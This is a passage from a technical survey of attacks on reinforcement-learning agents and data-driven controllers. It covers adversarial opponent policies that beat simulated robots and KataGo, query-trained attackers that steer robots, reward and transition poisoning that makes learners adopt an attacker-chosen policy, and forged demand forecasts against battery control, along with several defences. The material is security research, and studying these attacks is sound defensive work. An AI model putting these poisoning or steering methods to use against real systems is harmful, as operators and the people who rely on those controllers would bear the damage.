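In this comparison, the look-ahead attacker can choose when to attack and can make larger single changes. The battery example shows that larger changes alone can give it an advantage. Changing an action by e adds 2.618e² to the total cost whenever it happens, so timing is irrelevant. If the changes can total five units, a single change of five adds 65, while five changes of one unit add 13. The spacecraft experiment does not separate the effects of timing and size.

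Real attackers may also have access for only a short time. *Understanding Minimal Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) found that in MuJoCo, attacks during one brief, continuous window could be as damaging as attacks at separate moments.

### Learning the attack from queries

The 2019 attacker needs the victim's weights and can only push the victim away from good actions. Leading the victim to a particular place requires knowing which actions lead there, and the victim's network doesn't contain this information. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore trained a second agent to steer the victim. This agent doesn't need the weights, but it does need a working copy of the victim and its environment to practise on. It earns a reward for every step that brings the victim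 closer to the attacker's goal.

The victims were two simulated robots, a simple one called Point and a two-wheeled one called Car, that drove to randomly placed goals. One version of the attacker saw the victim's sensor readings and actions, and the other saw only the actions. Both also knew the distance to the attacker's goal. The table gives the average number of goals reached per 1,000-step episode when the victim's and attacker's goals were at least 0.5 units apart.

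| Robot | What the attacker sees | Attacker's goals reached | Victim's goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Readings and actions | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Point | Actions only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car | Readings and actions | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Car | Actions only | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The attacker with less information did better on both robots. Lee and colleagues suggest that the victim's actions already contain enough information and that the readings only add noise to the learning. An attacker could in principle ignore the extra information, so the result concerns how easily the attackers learn. For Point, four of the five attackers that saw only actions learned well, compared with two of the five that saw everything, which alone could explain most of the gap in the averages.

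Feedback weakens this kind of attack, because the victim corrects its course at the next step. Victims that often used their motors at full power were the hardest to steer, perhaps because they corrected more forcefully. Full-power control conflicts with the smoothing that helps protect agents against observation attacks. It also wears out machinery, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

Training against the attacker helped only when the victim had already learned its task. For vulnerable victims with goals at least 0.5 units apart, this extra training cut the attacker's score from 10.8 goals to 6.0 and raised the victim's from 1.0 to 5.7. It also lowered the victim's score when there was no attack, from 11.5 to 9.4. Victims trained from scratch under attack did not become robust.

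### An opponent that wins by falling over

An attacker often can't reach the victim's sensors, motors or physics but can act in the same environment. For example, a driver can swerve in front of an autonomous car. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of attacker in two-player games between simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the victims for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps by self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents.

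The attacker controls the opposing robot and can observe the victim's actions but not its weights. Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's weights and trained the opponent with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim. The opponent received a positive reward for winning, a negative one for losing or drawing, and no reward for behaving strangely.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. In a penalty shoot-out game, the adversary also won without standing up.

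The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a robot loses if it falls. The adversary knelt in the centre of the ring and won 88% of games against one victim, but only 62% and 45% against two others, which normal opponents beat more often. The attack did worse still with four-legged robots. The researchers attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to influence the victim, 15 compared with 24 for the humanoids.

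Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim, a runner, to the adversary, a blocker, to find out how the blocker won. The blinded runner always received the same typical starting position in place of the blocker's real position. The table shows how often the runner lost.

| Opponent | Runner can see opponent | Runner is blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | about 1% |

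Blinding the runner made it much worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have won mainly because of how the runner reacted to seeing it, rather than by getting in the runner's way.

Fine-tuning the runner against this adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the fine-tuned runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Fine-tuning had apparently removed the runner's harmful reaction to the first adversary's posture, but it didn't prevent an attack through physical contact.

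Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train stronger attackers by having GPT-4o, a language model, write their reward functions. In each round, the model wrote four reward functions, compared the attackers trained with them, and revised the best function. A second component identified states where a poor action would hurt the victim most, and gave the attacker extra rewards for influencing the victim there. Their attacker won 85% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 51% for their own run of Gleave and colleagues' method. The original study of that method reported 86%, so the improvement may partly reflect differences in the victims or the training. The new method also did better in three simulated motorway tasks, with success rates of 54% to 60% compared with 27% to 33%.

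### Whether a strange opponent changes the dynamics

From the victim's point of view, a fixed opponent is part of the environment. If the opponent follows policy ν and chooses action b in state s, the victim's transition function is

T_victim(s′|s, a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) T(s′|s, a, b)

Replacing a normal opponent with an adversarial one changes ν, which changes T_victim. The replacement is therefore a dynamics attack by this definition, even though the laws of physics stay the same. The victim's readings are accurate, because the other robot really is lying in a heap, so checking them against a sensor that the attacker can't reach would show no discrepancy.

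Yet the blinding test shows that the first adversary did its harm through the runner's observations. Its posture affected the runner's body mainly by changing the runner's actions, whereas the second adversary interfered with the body directly. What the attacker alters and how the harm reaches the victim are therefore separate questions. The battery's LQR controller would be safe from an opponent that only looks strange, because its formula gives no weight to anything that cannot affect the battery, but a trained network may give weight to such things.

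### Superhuman Go programs

The robots in these games were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They objected to letting the attacker add moves to the board, because someone who could force the victim to play a particular move could simply make it resign.

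KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search predicts the opponent's replies with KataGo's own network, which makes sense if the opponent plays like KataGo. The attacker's search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker must therefore be able to query that network on any position, but does not need access to its weights. The attacker started with a randomly initialised network and trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo.

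The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It tricked KataGo into passing, then passed too, which ended the game while a few of the attacker's stones still kept KataGo from scoring a large territory. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring.

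The ring attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when it played without search. The attack won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72% at 10 million positions per move. The attacker lost to human amateurs, but its strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

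In Go, an adversary can't trip the victim, and KataGo has the rules built in and receives the whole board as input. Its search can still go wrong because it predicts replies that this unusual opponent wouldn't make, and because its network misjudges the safety of ring-shaped groups. More search makes the attack less effective but doesn't reliably correct the misjudgement.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun using, was to start a small share of training games from positions that contained the ring attack. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts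 of the board more directly. The table gives results for new attackers against the first two defences.

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
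| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Both defences worked against the attacks that KataGo had trained on. But KataGo did not learn an idea of a ring general enough to protect it against other versions of the attack, which look only slightly different to people. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. That attacker used 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and the separately trained ring attacker used less than 5%. Ring attacks also beat the vision transformer, so the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only meets opponents like itself may never have to learn to handle some positions.

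The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo was harder to exploit when it searched deeply, and when its search was raised from 256 to 1,024 positions, training an attacker took slightly more than four times as much compute. But the defences still fail if an attacker finds even one variation of the ring that they don't cover.

### Tests on physical robots

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a later version of the 2019 paper, Pan, Xiao and colleagues added a test on a real robot. They trained an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera, to drive around an enclosure without hitting anything. They printed a patterned patch designed to make the robot choose a bad action, such as driving into a wall. To allow for imperfect printing and placement, they optimised the pattern over many random positions, rotations and changes of brightness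 and contrast.

They tested the patch from 50 viewing angles. When the patch was straight in front of the robot, the attack succeeded 55% of the time with knowledge of the robot's network and 50% without it. In four off-centre positions, the success rates fell to between 29% and 48%. They reported no comparison with an ordinary picture in the same places, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern. Although the patch was a real object, it affected the robot only through its camera, so this was an observation attack. The paper's experiments with changed physics were done only in simulation.

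*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) attacked a four-legged robot with a learned walking controller. The researchers trained an attacker to find sequences of small disturbances that combined several kinds of input. They limited these to disturbances the robot might realistically meet in use, which makes the failures more relevant than those caused by arbitrary changes to its inputs. A sequence of attacks on the robot's observations could destabilise a state-of-the-art controller even on flat ground. The researchers also demonstrated weaknesses on a real robot and used the attacks to make the controller more robust.

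These robot tests provide physical evidence mainly for attacks through observation. Xiao and colleagues' changes to mass and friction, Schott and colleagues' moving cars, both of Lee and colleagues' attacks on motor commands, and Gleave and colleagues' wrestling and running robots were all simulated. The Go attacks don't need to transfer to the physical world, because the attacker practises the same game that the victim plays in use.

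## From 2019: poisoning the dynamics or the data used in training

The attacks on trained agents looked for situations in which the victim's fixed policy fails. An attacker with access to the training process can instead choose the policy that the victim learns. The attacker does not need to intervene after training, because the victim will carry out the harmful policy by itself.

### Making a bad policy look best

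Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, asked how little an attacker must change an environment to make a learner prefer a policy of the attacker's choice. Their victim maximises its average reward per step, written ρ. If T is the true transition function and π† the target policy, the attacker looks for a false transition function T̂ that solves

minimise over T̂: ‖T̂ − T‖, subject to ρ(π†, T̂) ≥ ρ(π, T̂) + ε for every other policy π

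The margin ε makes the target policy clearly the best, so a small error by the learner doesn't undo the attack. An attacker who changes rewards solves the same problem with R̂ in place of T̂. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to compare the target with policies that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions, that means 100 comparisons instead of about 10³⁰.

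Suppose a pump earns a reward of 1 for every hour it runs and nothing while it is broken. When it is broken, a repair has a 50% chance of success each hour. The agent can run the pump gently, with a 10% chance of a breakdown each hour, or hard, with a 30% chance. If p is the chance of a breakdown, the average reward is 0.5/(0.5 + p), so the gentle setting is better. The attacker wants the agent to choose the hard setting, with an average reward higher by a margin of 0.1, and changes only the breakdown probabilities.

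| What the attacker changes | Breakdown chance, gentle | Breakdown chance, hard | Average reward, gentle | Average reward, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| Gentle setting only | 45.2% | 30% | 0.525 | 0.625 |
| Both settings equally | 24.9% | 15.1% | 0.668 | 0.768 |

Changing both settings reduces the largest shift from 35 percentage points to 15. Either way, the agent ends up running the real pump hard and earns 0.625 an hour, a quarter less than it could.

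The attacker could also leave the transition probabilities unchanged and lower the reward for a gentle hour from 1 to 0.63. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that such a reward attack always exists, for any target policy and any margin. An attack on the transitions may be impossible, for example when every state and action earns the same reward, because all policies then have the same average reward whatever the transitions. In the pump example, an attacker who can change only the gentle setting's transition probabilities cannot achieve a margin above 0.29, because a pump that broke down after every gentle hour would still earn 0.33 on average.

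Rakhsha and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a transition attack. Leaving out a small correction that keeps every transition possible, it requires, for each rival action a that the attacker still has to make worse,

R(s, π†(s)) − R(s, a) + (expected value of the next state under π† − lowest value of any state) ≥ ε(1 + D)

D is the longest average time the target policy takes to get from one state to another. The proof constructs the attack by redirecting the rival actions towards the state with the lowest value, which for the pump is "broken". The two settings earn the same immediate reward, the difference in value is 0.875, and D is 3.3 hours, so the condition guarantees margins up to about 0.20. The true limit of 0.29 is higher because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

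In a test with four states arranged in a line, transition attacks became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85, while reward attacks remained possible but required larger changes. Transition attacks also took longer to compute. With 100 states, the general transition attack took 157 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for the reward attack.

### Poisoning an agent while it learns

So far the victim has planned with a false description of the pump, though the pump itself could be working normally. Rakhsha and colleagues also considered a victim that learns by trial and error, so the attacker has to supply each false outcome as it happens. The attacker does this by drawing the next state from T̂ instead of T, which makes this a dynamics attack during training.

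The attack that needs the smallest changes against a planner can then be a poor choice. An attacker that changes both settings of the pump must keep intervening for as long as the agent runs the pump hard, while one that changes only the gentle setting can intervene less and less, because the agent tries that setting less often as it learns. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the average amount of tampering in the second kind of attack falls towards zero against any learner whose average loss from poor choices vanishes. They confirmed this in simulations with UCRL, a standard learning algorithm, averaged over 20 runs.

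The attacker needs to know the original rewards and transition probabilities, but not which algorithm the victim uses. In the first paper, the attacker changes either the rewards or the transitions. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer follow-up, allows the attacker to change both.

### A table of values and a linear controller

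Many learners train only on a file of past experience, without interacting with the environment. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents one method for attacking two such learners. Each record in the file contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The victim estimates the dynamics and rewards from these records, then computes the best policy for its estimates. The attacker knows this procedure and changes only the recorded rewards, by as little as possible.

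The first victim keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The attacker requires

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a

Once the attacker fixes the target policy, the Bellman equation linking Q to the rewards is linear. The problem is then convex, so a standard solver can find the best attack rather than just a local optimum. A solution exists for every target policy.

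The paper's simplest example has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, so staying has a value of 10 and moving a value of 9. To make the victim always move, with a margin of 1, the attacker swaps the two rewards in all four records. An attack on the transitions alone could not achieve this, because an agent that always chooses "stay" earns the maximum of 1 per step wherever it ends up. In a larger grid task, the attacker redirected the agent by changing the rewards by 2.64, compared with an original size of 21.61, both measured as the square root of summed squares.

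The second victim is an LQR controller that estimates its equations and its cost function from the file. It always learns a rule of the form u = Kx + k, where k is a constant, so the attacker can only teach it rules of that form. Ma and colleagues chose a target rule by inventing a cost function with a different destination and solving the LQR equations for it. The controller should have driven a simulated vehicle to the origin, but after the attack it drove the vehicle to a point one unit away. The attack left the gains in K almost unchanged and moved one entry of k from 0 to 1.35. Over 400 records, the changes to the rewards had a combined size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves.

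The battery shows why this works. If the attacker subtracts 2x from every recorded cost, x² + u² becomes

x² − 2x + u² = (x − 1)² + u² − 1

The constant −1 does not affect the choice of action, so the controller learns to hold the battery one unit away from its proper target. That adds 1 to the true cost every hour, as much as a sensor that always reads one unit too high. The harm from forged readings ends when the attacker stops forging them, but this controller keeps its false target until someone retrains it.

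### What false costs cannot teach

In *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, Huang and Zhu (2022) prove that a small falsification of the cost function changes the learned rule by at most a fixed multiple of the falsification. They also give conditions for deciding in advance whether the attacker can teach a given rule. The attacker cannot teach a rule that makes the system unstable, because such a rule is never optimal for this kind of cost function.

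The attacker cannot teach the controller some stable rules either. For the battery, any penalty of the form Qx² + Ru² leads to a gain K = P/(P + R) between 0 and 1. A gain of 1.5 would make the battery overshoot its target every hour and still settle, but no such penalty makes that gain optimal. The known equations of a linear controller help the attacker calculate an attack, but the controller's rigid form limits what the attack can achieve. False rewards can teach a table of values any rule, because the table has no such form.

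Ma and colleagues had to solve a stricter substitute problem for LQR, which generally makes the attack larger than necessary. Huang and Zhu avoid this by requiring all the false costs to fit a single quadratic function, which also makes the forgery harder to notice. In their test, a falsification of 2.3% of the size of the cost data made a simulated vehicle fly close to (1, 0, −1) instead of to the origin.

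They also attacked a learner that receives costs one at a time and improves its rule as it goes. The attacker computes one false cost function beforehand and uses it to replace each cost signal. The learner's constants converged to 0.52, 0.01 and −0.51, close to the target values of 0.53, 0 and −0.53. This attacker must know the system's equations, whereas an attacker who alters the file needs only the original file.

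### The learner as the system under control

An attacker who alters data as they arrive must decide how much to change now and how much later. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attack*, treat this as an optimal control problem. The learner's current model is the state, the alteration is the action, and the learner's update rule is the dynamics.

Suppose the battery's operator keeps a running estimate m of average demand, and updates it each hour from the latest measurement z:

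m(t+1) = 0.9m(t) + 0.1z(t)

If the attacker adds one unit to every measurement, the estimate is too high by 0.1 after one hour and by 0.65 after ten. Because the update is linear, the attacker faces an LQR problem if it wants to keep m near a false value with little effort and measures both the distance from that value and the effort by their squares. The learner takes the place of the battery in this problem.

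The attacker usually doesn't know what data will arrive next. Zhang and Zhu tried one attacker that plans ahead with a model and another that learns by reinforcement learning. Both performed nearly as well as an attacker that knew the distribution of the data in advance.

### Controllers computed directly from recordings

Control engineers have also begun to skip estimating a model. In direct data-driven control, the designer feeds recorded inputs and states into an optimisation that returns a controller. Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) works like MPC, but predicts from combinations of past recordings instead of from a model's equations. With clean recordings of a linear system, it chooses the same actions as MPC.

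Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, found that small, well-chosen changes to the recorded data used to design a controller could seriously degrade its performance and even make the system unstable. Finding the most harmful change is a non-convex problem with the designer's optimisation nested inside it, so their algorithm finds only a local optimum. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, attacked a predictive controller by differentiating through its optimisation to find how each change in the data would alter the solution. They left to later work the case where the attacker only partly knows the controller's parameters.

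*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that no longer requires the attacker to know the designer's method. The system follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and every state variable is measured. The designer runs an experiment with sufficiently varied inputs, stores the results, and computes some linear rule u = Kx that stabilises the system described by the data. The attacker reads the stored file and changes the states but not the inputs.

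In the simplest version, the attacker takes each recorded step from x(t) to x(t+1) and replaces the second state with x(t+1) + δx(t). The data then describe a system with A + δI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix. If the designer's rule multiplies some pattern of deviations by μ at each step in this false system, it multiplies the same pattern by μ − δ in the real one. The designer has chosen the rule so that every μ has an absolute value less than 1. If δ is at least 2 or at most −2, every μ − δ has an absolute value greater than 1, so every deviation grows.

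The guarantee covers every rule the designer could choose, which is why it needs such a large δ. The table shows what happens to the battery when the designer uses LQR.

| Shift δ | Next state according to the poisoned data | Rule the designer computes | Real deviation after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x − u | u = 0.618x | 0.38x |
| −1 | −u | u = 0 | x |
| −1.5 | −0.5x − u | u = −0.266x | 1.27x |
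| −2 | −x − u | u = −0.618x | 1.62x |

Any δ below −1 is enough against this designer. A more cautious designer could still be safe at δ = −1.5 by using, for example, the rule u = 0.25x, which stabilises both the false battery and the real one. Digge and colleagues prove that such a rule always exists when the size of δ is below 2. An attacker who knows the design method can therefore succeed with a smaller forgery.

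The simple version has a flaw when the file contains one continuous recording, because the end of each step must match the start of the next. Digge and colleagues' second construction therefore builds a complete false history. At each step, the attacker needs to know how the falsification so far would have evolved. To work this out, the attacker finds a combination of recorded steps whose starting states add up to the current falsification and whose inputs cancel out. Because the system is linear, applying the same combination to the states that followed those steps gives the answer. The attacker then adds δ times the current false state to this result and moves to the next step.

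Digge and colleagues stress that their attacker doesn't know A or B. The attacker doesn't need to, because it has a complete recording of every state and input, and in the noise-free case that recording determines A and B exactly.

They tested both constructions on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs, using a 15-step recording and δ = −2. The design software reported success each time, but the simulated reactor diverged. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise, but stronger noise required a larger δ.

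Digge and colleagues call the attack difficult to detect because the false history obeys a consistent set of equations. In the reactor test, however, the false states grew exponentially and soon differed greatly from the true ones. The false battery would be just as suspicious, since its deviation would change sign every hour when idle. Anyone who knows that an idle battery roughly keeps its charge could reject the file. They propose no defence, but suggest that an attacker who shifted only the directions closest to instability might need smaller changes.

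### Passing the designer's test

In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026), Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues assume a designer who checks the data. The designer has some prior knowledge of A and none of B, and scores how badly the recording fits the best model consistent with that knowledge. A score above a threshold triggers an alarm. The attacker knows the true system, the design method and the test, and alters sensor readings as they arrive.

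Tsuboi and colleagues prove that only one family of linear changes leaves the score unchanged for any data. The attacker must apply the same rotation or reflection to every reading, scaled to match the noise, and the change must not contradict what the designer knows about A. With a single state variable, the only option besides doing nothing is to reverse the sign of the readings. The battery then appears to drain when charged and fill when discharged. The designer computes u = −0.618x, and the real deviation grows by 62% an hour, as in the attack with δ = −2. Unlike in that attack, the idle battery appears to keep its charge, so checking it while idle doesn't reveal the attack. But a designer who knew which way the charger works would notice the reversal at once.

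On a benchmark system, the attack produced a controller under which deviations eventually grew by a factor of 2.67 per step, while the anomaly score stayed at practically zero. An earlier method that changed the data by a similar amount reached a factor of only 1.23 and raised the score to about 22,000.

### Misleading a learner by pushing the system

An attacker can also interfere with the system while training data is being recorded, rather than edit the data itself. If the attacker returns the battery to its target at the end of every hour, deviations appear to correct themselves, and the learner learns to do nothing. Once the attacker stops, the deviations persist because the learner does not correct them. The recorded data is accurate, so checking it against the sensors would reveal no error.

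*Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses this idea for defence. The adversary doesn't know the system's equations, so it records the system's behaviour to learn the most damaging attack of the form a = Kx. The defender knows the equations and adds its own feedback during the recording so that the adversary learns a less damaging attack. Because this feedback really changes the system's dynamics, the deception doesn't depend on the adversary's learning algorithm.

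In the simplest example, a system returns to rest by itself at a rate of 1, and the penalty on the adversary's effort is so small that the adversary's best attack would destabilise the system. The defender adds the feedback −4.1x, which raises the apparent rate to 5.1. The adversary then learns the attack a = 0.2x. When the defender removes the extra feedback, this attack only slows the return to a rate of 0.8.

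For larger systems, the defender has to balance matching the adversary's attack to the intended one against keeping the extra feedback small. Fotiadis and colleagues solve this with a form of gradient descent and prove that it converges under certain conditions. The table gives their results for a simulated aircraft, with disturbance measured as the total squared deviation over time. A lower penalty on effort makes the adversary more aggressive.

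| Adversary's price of effort | Disturbance without deception | Disturbance with deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unstable | 0.0079 |
| 0.4 | 0.0228 | 0.0079 |
| 0.6 | 0.0082 | 0.0079 |
| 0.8 | 0.0081 | 0.0079 |

The defence makes a large difference only against aggressive adversaries. The defender must also act while the adversary is recording and know roughly what the adversary wants, although in one test the defence suppressed most of the attack despite wrong assumptions about the adversary's priorities. An attacker can use the same method to mislead a controller as it learns, and Fotiadis and colleagues note that this version is mathematically easier.

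### Working with data that may be false

Power grid operators can test whether their meters agree because they know the measurement matrix H, but designers of data-driven controllers lack this check. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that without such knowledge, no test of the recording alone can reliably detect poisoning. A stored output of 5 may be a true reading from one sensor, or a reading of 10 from a sensor twice as sensitive that an attacker has halved. If the attacker halves the entire recording, it is identical to a true recording from the first sensor, so any test must give the same result for both. Knowing how many sensors the attacker can reach doesn't help.

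Shinohara and colleagues assume that the inputs and some of the outputs are in protected storage. They prove that the unprotected outputs then do not improve what a designer can guarantee in the worst case. In particular, the designer cannot guarantee that an unprotected output will stay within a safety limit.

Their remedy, Secure DeePC, therefore first controls the system with the protected recordings alone while collecting new measurements. Once the inputs have varied enough, it uses these measurements to reconstruct the true values of the unprotected recordings, then switches to ordinary DeePC with all the outputs. Under certain conditions, it matches MPC after a finite time with probability one. Shinohara and colleagues tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum.

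The reconstruction works only if the whole state of the system can be determined from the protected outputs. It also requires genuine new measurements, so its guarantee does not cover an attacker who can forge live sensor readings as well as old records. The controller cannot enforce limits on the unprotected outputs until the reconstruction is complete. A system that needs those limits immediately would need protected recordings of those outputs from the start.

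## 2022: forged forecasts against a model-based controller

A controller with correct equations and clean data can still act on a false forecast. In the attack that Li and colleagues studied, the battery's controller receives a forged demand forecast and computes the best plan for demand that won't occur.

### From a false forecast to a false plan

The derivation starts from linear dynamics with an external input, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + CS(t). Let u stand for the whole list of actions over T steps, and S for the whole demand series. One equation then gives all the future states at once:

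x = a + Mu + NS

Here a is the path the system would follow with no actions and no demand. The matrices M and N, built from A, B and C, give the effect of each action and each hour's demand on every later state. For the battery, every nonzero entry of N is 1, because a unit of demand that enters in one hour remains in every later hour.

The total cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with Q and R applied at every step. As a function of u it is shaped like a bowl, and the controller picks the lowest point:

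u* = −Z⁻¹MᵀQ(a + NS), where Z = R + MᵀQM

The matrix Z measures how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. If the attacker adds an error e to the forecast, the controller plans with S + e instead of S, and its plan û differs from the right one by

û − u* = −Z⁻¹Le, where L = MᵀQN

The starting state and the true demand have dropped out. The error in the plan is linear in the forgery, so doubling e doubles it. The added cost grows faster. The bottom of a bowl is flat, so a very small error in the plan costs almost nothing, and the cost rises with the square of the error:

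ΔJ = (û − u*)ᵀ Z (û − u*) = eᵀΨe, where Ψ = LᵀZ⁻¹L

### The most expensive forgery

The attacker may choose any e within the budget δ for the whole forecast. Ψ only rescales certain patterns of error, its eigenvectors, and each pattern's scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Every forgery is a mixture of these patterns, and the cost it adds is the sum of each pattern's squared share times its eigenvalue. The attacker therefore adds the most cost, δ²λ₁, by using the whole budget on the pattern v₁ with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁.

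The forgeries +δv₁ and −δv₁ do equal harm. Neither depends on the true forecast or the starting state, so an attacker who knows the equations and the cost function can prepare either one in advance.

Li and colleagues don't give λ₁ for their battery, but its equation determines the value. With a single hour to plan, the best action is half of x + S. A forecast that is wrong by e makes the action wrong by e/2 and leaves the battery wrong by e/2, which adds e²/2 in total. With two hours, the added cost is

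1.4e₁² + 1.6e₁e₂ + 0.6e₂²

With a budget of 1, the worst forgery adds 0.85 to the first hour's forecast and 0.53 to the second's, which results in a cost of 1.89. Raising the first forecast by 0.53 and lowering the second by 0.85 results in a cost of only 0.11, because the two errors largely cancel.

For T hours, λ₁ = g²/(1 + g), where g = 1/(4 sin²(π/(4T + 2))). For large T, λ₁ is about 0.4T², so planning twice as far ahead makes the worst forgery about four times as damaging. The table compares the worst forgery with two simpler ones, all with δ = 1.

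| Hours planned | Worst forgery (λ₁) | Same amount added to every hour | Random forgery, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1,030 | 860 | 25 |
| 120 | 5,880 | 4,860 | 60 |

In the worst forgery, every hour's error has the same sign. The errors are largest at the start and shrink towards zero at the end, because an early error affects the battery for longest. A random forgery does about 1% as much damage over 120 hours, since its errors mostly cancel. For this battery, an attacker who knew that errors accumulate, but knew none of the equations, could exaggerate every hour equally and do 83% of the maximum damage.

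### The tests on electricity demand

Li and colleagues tested the attack on two kinds of series. One was synthetic, generated by ARIMA, a standard statistical model, and lasted 50 steps. The other was 120 hours of hourly electricity consumption from 2015 for American Electric Power, part of the PJM grid in the eastern United States. They ran three attacks, one each to raise the control cost, the largest single action and the total control effort (the sum of all charging and discharging). Each percentage is the average rise in the quantity its attack targeted.

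| Series | Budget δ | Control cost | Largest action | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.3 | 7.4% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Synthetic | 1 | 82% | 15% | 4% |
| Synthetic | 3 | 740% | 47% | 13% |
| PJM | 2 | 85% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| PJM | 7 | 1,000% | 20% | 4.3% |
| PJM | 20 | 8,500% | 53% | 12% |

The paper's abstract reports a 13% rise in total effort on real data, but its results section reports 12% for PJM and 13% for the synthetic series.

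On both series, a budget ten times as large raises the cost by a hundred times as much, which matches the δ² growth that the theory predicts. Random forgeries of the same size did significantly less damage (p < 0.01), but they are a weak comparison, given how much damage an equal shift in every hour would do.

How small the forgeries are depends on the size of the demand. At δ = 2, the worst forgery adds about 23,500 to the PJM cost. If that is a rise of 85%, the normal cost is about 27,700, roughly what a steady demand of 15 units an hour would produce. Relative to that demand, a budget of 2 changes the forecast for any hour by at most 0.26 units, or less than 2%. A budget of 20 changes the first hours by about 2.6 units, or 17%. Li and colleagues describe the perturbations behind the 8,500% figure as tiny to the human eye, but a forecast 17% too high in the first hours might well attract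 attention.

The 8,500% figure also requires a very large battery. By the end of the period, the forgery has pushed the battery's charge nearly 200 units off target, or about 13 hours of average demand. The cost formula keeps penalising this growing error, but a real battery would have been full or empty long before then.

### Attacks on limits

With limits on charging, there is usually no formula for the best plan, so Li and colleagues use a gradient. Let h be the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the largest action. The forgery is approximately

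Ŝ = S + δ ∇h / ‖∇h‖

The gradient ∇h combines the effect of each hour's forecast on the optimiser's plan with the effect of the plan on h. Existing software can compute the first effect by differentiating the solution of a convex optimisation problem.

For the battery without limits, the planned action for an hour in the middle of the period weights that hour's forecast by 0.447, each neighbouring hour's by 0.171 and those of the hours beyond by 0.065. An attacker should therefore forge only the few hours around the largest action to raise that action, but shift the forecasts for almost every hour to raise total effort. The forgeries in the experiments had these shapes. At δ = 20 on the PJM data, the largest action reached its permitted maximum in every case.

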